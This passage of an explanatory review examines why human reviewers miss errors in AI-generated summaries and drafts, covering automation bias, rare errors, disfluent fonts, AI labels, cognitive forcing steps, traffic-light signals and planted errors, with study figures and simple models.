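In other situations, doctors trust AI too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Medical Economics reports that about three quarters of studies on the subject found *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to override a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore make them reject good drafts along with bad ones.

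### Machine advice without prose

People deferred to machines long before the machines could write well. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong suggestions about mammograms, presented without persuasive prose, cut novices' accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% and experts' from 82.3% to 45.5%. In the dermatology study, a wrong verdict without any explanation harmed lay people about two thirds as much as a wrong verdict with a written explanation.

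Automation bias may also make reviewers search less for evidence. *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. A reviewer affected this way would look the same as one who stopped at a summary because it reads well. NEJM Clinician describes the risk in the Pakistani trial as a "fluency trap", but the trial varied only whether the advice was correct. Sánchez notes that the role of fluent language remains untested.

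People might defer just as much to any source of advice that is usually right, whether or not it is a machine. In Singh's experiment, an AI label made no clear difference to what developers accepted, and in the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% of reviewers said they initially trust AI-written changes less than human-written ones. To test whether the source matters, researchers would need to give people the same wrong advice under a machine's name and under a colleague's, and compare how often they follow it.

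### Errors too rare to expect

People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, such as a weapon in X-ray images of luggage. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors in their study may similarly have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. In that study, 22% of the drafts contained errors. If serious errors are rarer than that in everyday use, doctors may miss an even larger share of them.

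A simple model shows how this can happen to a reviewer whose eyesight and knowledge stay the same. Suppose that each draft arouses some level of suspicion. Suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both good and flawed drafts, but the average is $d$ higher for flawed ones. Let $p$ be the share of drafts that are flawed. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should challenge a draft when her suspicion is above the midpoint between the two averages by more than:

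$$x^* = \frac{1}{d}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With $d = 2$, she misses 16% of flawed drafts when half of all drafts are flawed. She misses 35% when 22% are flawed, as in Biro's study, and 83% when only 2% are. She is equally good at telling flawed drafts from good ones in all three cases, but when flaws are rare, most of her suspicions are false alarms, so she raises fewer of them.

This assumes that a miss is no worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 49 times as bad, she should use the midpoint as her threshold even when only 2% of drafts are flawed, and she will again miss 16% of the flawed ones. So a reviewer who checks less for good reasons should become more careful when the stakes rise. If she keeps missing errors she knows are dangerous, her attention has probably drifted.

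### Telling the explanations apart

One large experiment could compare these explanations. Researchers would plant known errors in AI summaries and randomly vary the five things in the table: the time allowed, the consequences of missing an error, the named author, the share of summaries with errors, and the wording. They would record whether each reviewer opened the source, how long she read it, and which errors she corrected. A separate group would do the same work without a summary, to show how many mistakes people make on their own.

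More than one explanation could be right. If clumsy wording helped only hurried reviewers catch errors, for example, that would suggest that people rely on ease of reading when they have no time for a better check. If clumsy wording made no difference to anyone, and a bare list of the summary's conclusions misled reviewers as much as the full summary did, prose style would probably matter little.

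Such an experiment would need far more people than the existing ones had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 21% to 11%, researchers would need about 200 reviewers in each group if each reviewer saw one planted error. Biro's study had 20 doctors, and the NYU study had 10 residents. Testing rare errors would be especially time-consuming, because if one summary in fifty is flawed, a reviewer has to read fifty summaries to provide a single result.

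## What has been tried to make readers check

A remedy can make people challenge AI output more often, or help them challenge the right parts. If the councillor learns to distrust every sentence in her summary, she will reject the false weight limit, but she may also reject the true repair cost. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to measure how people respond to correct output as well as flawed output.

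*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that participants overrode AI advice in 30.5% of trials, and that the advice was right in about two thirds of those cases. Richer displays of the advice made people agree with the AI more often, but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad.

### Hard-to-read print

If ease of reading makes people less careful, harder print might make them more careful, and in 2007 Adam Alter and three colleagues reported that it did. They gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, including the bat-and-ball problem. Students who read the puzzles in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45 on average, compared with 1.90 for those who read them in normal print. Alter's team believed that the students mistook the difficulty of the print for difficulty in the puzzles, and so thought harder. At least three bestselling books repeated the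 result.

*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment. The more than 7,300 participants averaged 1.43 correct answers with normal print and 1.42 with the hard-to-read font. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers with the hard-to-read font to 0.05 more, which rules out anything like the original effect.

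The original result came entirely from one puzzle, about how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. Of the 20 students who read it in a hard-to-read font, 16 solved it, but only 4 of the 20 who read it in normal print did. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it, so the group with normal print had probably done unusually badly.

Alter and colleagues later suggested that hard-to-read print helps only people who are able enough to benefit from more thought. Meyer and colleagues tested this by telling participants afterwards that the tempting answers were wrong and letting them try again. The 2,145 people who then solved everything had averaged 2.46 on their first attempt with normal print and 2.45 with the hard-to-read font.

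Spotting an error in a text is different from solving a puzzle. In the test closest to spotting errors, researchers ask people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. An earlier study found that people noticed the error more often when the font was hard to read, but Meyer and Frederick could not reproduce that result either.

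In the four experiments that timed people, those given hard-to-read print took 53 seconds over the puzzles instead of 50. Meyer and colleagues think slower reading may help memory, where the evidence for hard-to-read fonts is better. The councillor might therefore remember the wrong weight limit for longer but be no more likely to doubt it.

Other methods counter the effect of easy reading without changing the text. Asking people to judge each statement's truth as they read weakens the effect of repetition, at least for a while. Paying for accuracy also had some effect. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake sought AI advice less and answered more accurately.

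### Labels that say a machine wrote the text

China and the European Union both require labels on some AI-generated content, partly to make readers more careful with it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labels make such text less persuasive. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. Some read a label saying that an expert AI model had written it, others read that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest saw no label.

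The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that average by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). It also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Of those who saw the label, 94.6% believed it, so they hadn't overlooked it.

The result doesn't show that these readers were careless, because the researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages, leaving none for a suspicious reader to catch. The label also described the AI as an expert, which may have reassured people. The experiment shows that readers don't discount a sound argument just because it is labeled, which may be reasonable.

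In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang found that an AI label made accurate posts less credible to readers and false posts more credible, the opposite of what a useful label would do. They had GPT-4 write eight posts about food and health in the style of the Chinese social network Weibo, four accurate and four based on rumours that experts had debunked. Each of the 433 participants saw some of the posts with a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

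Lin and Zhang suggest that people think of machines as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more believable, but also as cold, which makes good explanations less believable. A simpler reason may be that the label just made people less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had used a pretest to pick accurate posts that people already found credible and false posts that people already doubted, so less certainty would move both sets of ratings towards the middle, as happened. Either way, readers became worse at telling true posts from false ones. The study used only eight posts, so the finding needs repeating on other topics.

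General warnings are no better at showing readers where an error might be. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that most respondents already knew that AI makes mistakes and gave low marks to phrases such as "AI can make mistakes". It recommends clear, practical advice on how to check. That seems sensible, but the respondents were rating the wording, and people don't always prefer the designs that help them most.

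### Making people think before they see the answer

A system can try to reduce anchoring by making people form their own impression before it shows them the AI's. Designers call this a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the person think.

The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI gave advice that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of how confident the AI was. Others had to make a choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the advice. Another group had no AI.

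The table shows how often people picked out the right ingredient to replace.

| How people got the advice | When the AI was wrong | On all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Advice straight away | 8% | 56% |
| Advice after a forcing step | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its advice straight away and 48% of the time after a forcing step. The forcing step helped substantially, but people who went through it still did much worse on those questions than people without any AI. The confidence note did no better than the explanation alone.

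Across all the questions, the forcing steps made no significant difference. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% after a forcing step. Forcing therefore increased rejection of wrong advice more than rejection of right advice, so people became slightly better at telling the two apart. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a small loss on good advice offset most of the gain. A forcing step would be more useful where the AI is less accurate, or where following a bad answer is much worse than rejecting a good one.

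People rated the systems with forcing steps as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64. The effect of forcing also varied with *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking. Among high scorers, forcing reduced the share who followed the wrong advice from 77% to 57%. Among the others, the drop from 50% to 37% was not statistically significant, although they did find the right ingredient more often with forcing. The high scorers benefited most but trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

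Later results are mostly disappointing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk. Doctors in the diagnosis trial and participants in the dermatology study also performed about equally well in either order.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested forcing with an AI whose advice became less accurate during the study. They asked 48 participants, over a third of them final-year medical students and the rest physicians, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The AI's advice was right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half of the participants gave their own classification before they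 saw the advice and could then change it. The others saw the advice first.

Judging first didn't help overall. In the last block, where every piece of advice was wrong, physicians who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Before seeing the advice, the physicians who judged first were as accurate in that block as in earlier ones, so many of them must have had the right answer and given it up. However, the researchers had also mismatched the sound and its picture in that block to signal that something was wrong, which may have confused people.

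*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to that of someone reading a summary. Its 214 participants received five writing tasks, such as analysing a long set of product reviews, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o. Three of the five had planted errors. Before giving a final verdict, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step in it changed, and others did both or neither.

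People accepted flawed drafts least often after the questions about assumptions, so Ghosh and colleagues recommend these. Acceptance was highest after the what-if questions, although users thought these more helpful. But neither kind of question led to acceptance rates reliably different from those with no questions.

Even the advantage of the questions about assumptions is uncertain. People who answered them judged the drafts most accurately in the raw figures, but least accurately in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks. The two analyses also give opposite results on whether people did better on the drafts with errors or the ones without, which is what would happen if right and wrong answers had been swapped in one of them. Until someone resolves this, the study is weak evidence for any of the designs.

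The councillor would also have trouble applying the method. A doctor can diagnose a patient before seeing an AI's diagnosis, but the councillor can't say what is in a sixty-page report before she reads something about it. Before opening the summary, she could instead list what she needs to know, including whether the engineers inspected every part of the bridge. That would make it easier to notice that the summary doesn't answer that question. None of these experiments tested such a list.

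### Signals that show where to look

People may stop at the summary because checking all of it takes too long. Marking the doubtful parts could save them most of that time. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies of 731 people in total, where explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI answers only when using them to check the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A link to the relevant page of a report therefore ought to help more than a link to the whole report. But adding links to summaries did little in Melumad and Yun's experiment, and moving a summary further down the page doesn't show readers which sentences to doubt.

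In June 2026, Qazi and colleagues, who ran the earlier trial with flawed diagnostic advice, reported a trial of such a signal. Its 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, along with an accuracy figure and a traffic-light rating based on three other models. A doctor can use the accuracy figure to judge how far to trust the AI in general, and the traffic light to decide which piece of advice needs a second look. Unlike a forcing step, the light takes almost no time on cases where nothing seems wrong.

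The weakness of a traffic light is that it can be green when the advice is wrong. Let $s$ be the share of errors that the light marks red, $c_r$ the chance that the doctor catches an error under a red light, and $c_g$ the chance that she catches one under a green light. Her overall chance of catching an error is:

$$c = s\,c_r + (1-s)\,c_g$$

Suppose she catches 40% of errors when there is no light. With the light, she studies the red cases closely and catches 80% of the errors there, but she relaxes on the green ones and catches only 10%. If the light marks 70% of errors red, she catches 59% overall. If it marks only 40% red, she catches 38%, slightly fewer than with no light. The light has to mark more than about 43% of the errors red for her to catch more than she would without it.

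Even the good light makes the errors it marks green more dangerous, because she will catch only 10% of them, down from 40%. These errors are unlikely to be random. A mistake that three other models don't flag is probably plausible, and a doctor might have struggled with it anyway.

Using three models helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. If each model independently misses 30% of errors, less than 3% of errors will get past all three. If they always miss the same errors, 30% will get past all three, and the second and third models add nothing. Models trained on similar texts probably fall somewhere in between.

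For summaries, the models also need the source. Three models given only the two-page summary about the bridge cannot detect that the engineers never inspected two bearings, and might well rate the summary green. Even with the full report, they still have to identify the note on page 47 as important enough to include.

Telling people an AI's general accuracy can mislead them too. Schlicker and colleagues told physicians that the AI was 96% accurate, based on published results for such systems. As the AI got worse, the physicians' average trust in it fell only from 3.40 to 3.03. Those who judged first became less confident in their initial classifications, although these were as accurate as before. After the experiment, only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led physicians to doubt themselves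 instead of the AI. That is plausible, but every physician saw the figure, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved without it.

People can also rely on a signal instead of checking, as they did with the uncertainty diagram in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. A useful trial of any signal would therefore report separately how many errors people caught under red and green lights, how much correct advice they rejected, and whether they opened the source.

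### Planted errors

Reviewers stop expecting serious errors because they are rare, and none of these remedies deals with that problem directly. Weapons in luggage are also rare, so many airports use *threat image projection*. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes the method. Software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. Screeners see threats more often and get feedback that they would otherwise hardly ever get. Airports can also use the results to find out who needs more training.

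In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planting targets also helps people find the real ones. Students searched screens of letters for rare targets, such as a T among shapes like an L. The researchers then mixed in extra screens that always contained a target, and circled it after the student answered.

In an experiment with 32 students, the planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%. Students missed about a quarter fewer real targets, with no increase in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that they searched in better places but no more thoroughly. On screens without a target, they looked at about the same number of letters as before (16.8 against 16.5), but they looked first at letters that resembled the target the researchers had planted most often.

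This also limits the method. In another experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When the researchers planted only one of these, students got no better at finding the other. Planting false weight limits in summaries might therefore teach reviewers to check numbers without helping them notice that two bearings are missing.

Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common, so the feedback itself may matter less than it seems. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews research indicating that feedback on every real case can even be harmful. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people become more inclined to report nothing the next time. A hospital that told its doctors each time a draft turned out to be fine might make them less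 watchful.

Researchers also used eye tracking to show people which parts of the screen they hadn't looked at yet, but people missed just as many rare targets in these searches. Software that shows the councillor which pages of a long report she hasn't opened might do better, since an unopened page is easier to overlook than part of a screen. But it would still have to get her to read those pages with some expectation of finding something.

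### What planting would require in a hospital

The earlier model of rare errors, in which a reviewer catches a larger share of flawed drafts when they are more common, gives a rough idea of how much extra work planting flawed drafts would create. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 drafts, 20 of them flawed, and plants enough flawed drafts to raise the flawed share to 22%, as in Biro's study.

| | No planting | With planting |
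|---|---|---|
| Extra drafts to review | 0 | 256 |
| Real flawed drafts caught, of 20 | 3 | 13 |
| Good drafts wrongly challenged, of 980 | 2 | 50 |

With planted errors, reviewers would catch about ten more real errors, but they would have a quarter more drafts to read and would challenge about 50 good ones instead of two. In this example, reviewers become more suspicious but no better at telling good drafts from bad. The trade is excellent if a false challenge takes two minutes to check against the record and a flawed draft could harm a patient, but much worse if reviewers rewrite correct drafts on a vague suspicion.

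Becker's students did better than this model predicts, because their false alarms didn't rise. But people can usually tell whether a letter is a T by looking straight at it, whereas a doctor checking a sentence in a draft also has to compare it with the record.

Researchers plant errors in AI output to measure how well people review it. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers altered some of an AI's ratings of teaching videos, then had experts check the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the altered ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest. But they revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% of cases where it was right, so they often noticed an error without changing their rating. The experiment didn't test whether planting errors makes people find more of them.

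A hospital that tried planting errors would have to keep every one of them out of patients' records. The software could reveal each error and restore the original text as soon as the doctor approved or corrected the draft. Given what happened with the T and the O, it should plant omissions as well as false statements, for example by deleting an allergy that the draft had mentioned. That is easy, but it is much harder to plant the omissions that the model itself tends to make, because someone first has to read the record to find out what the model leaves out.
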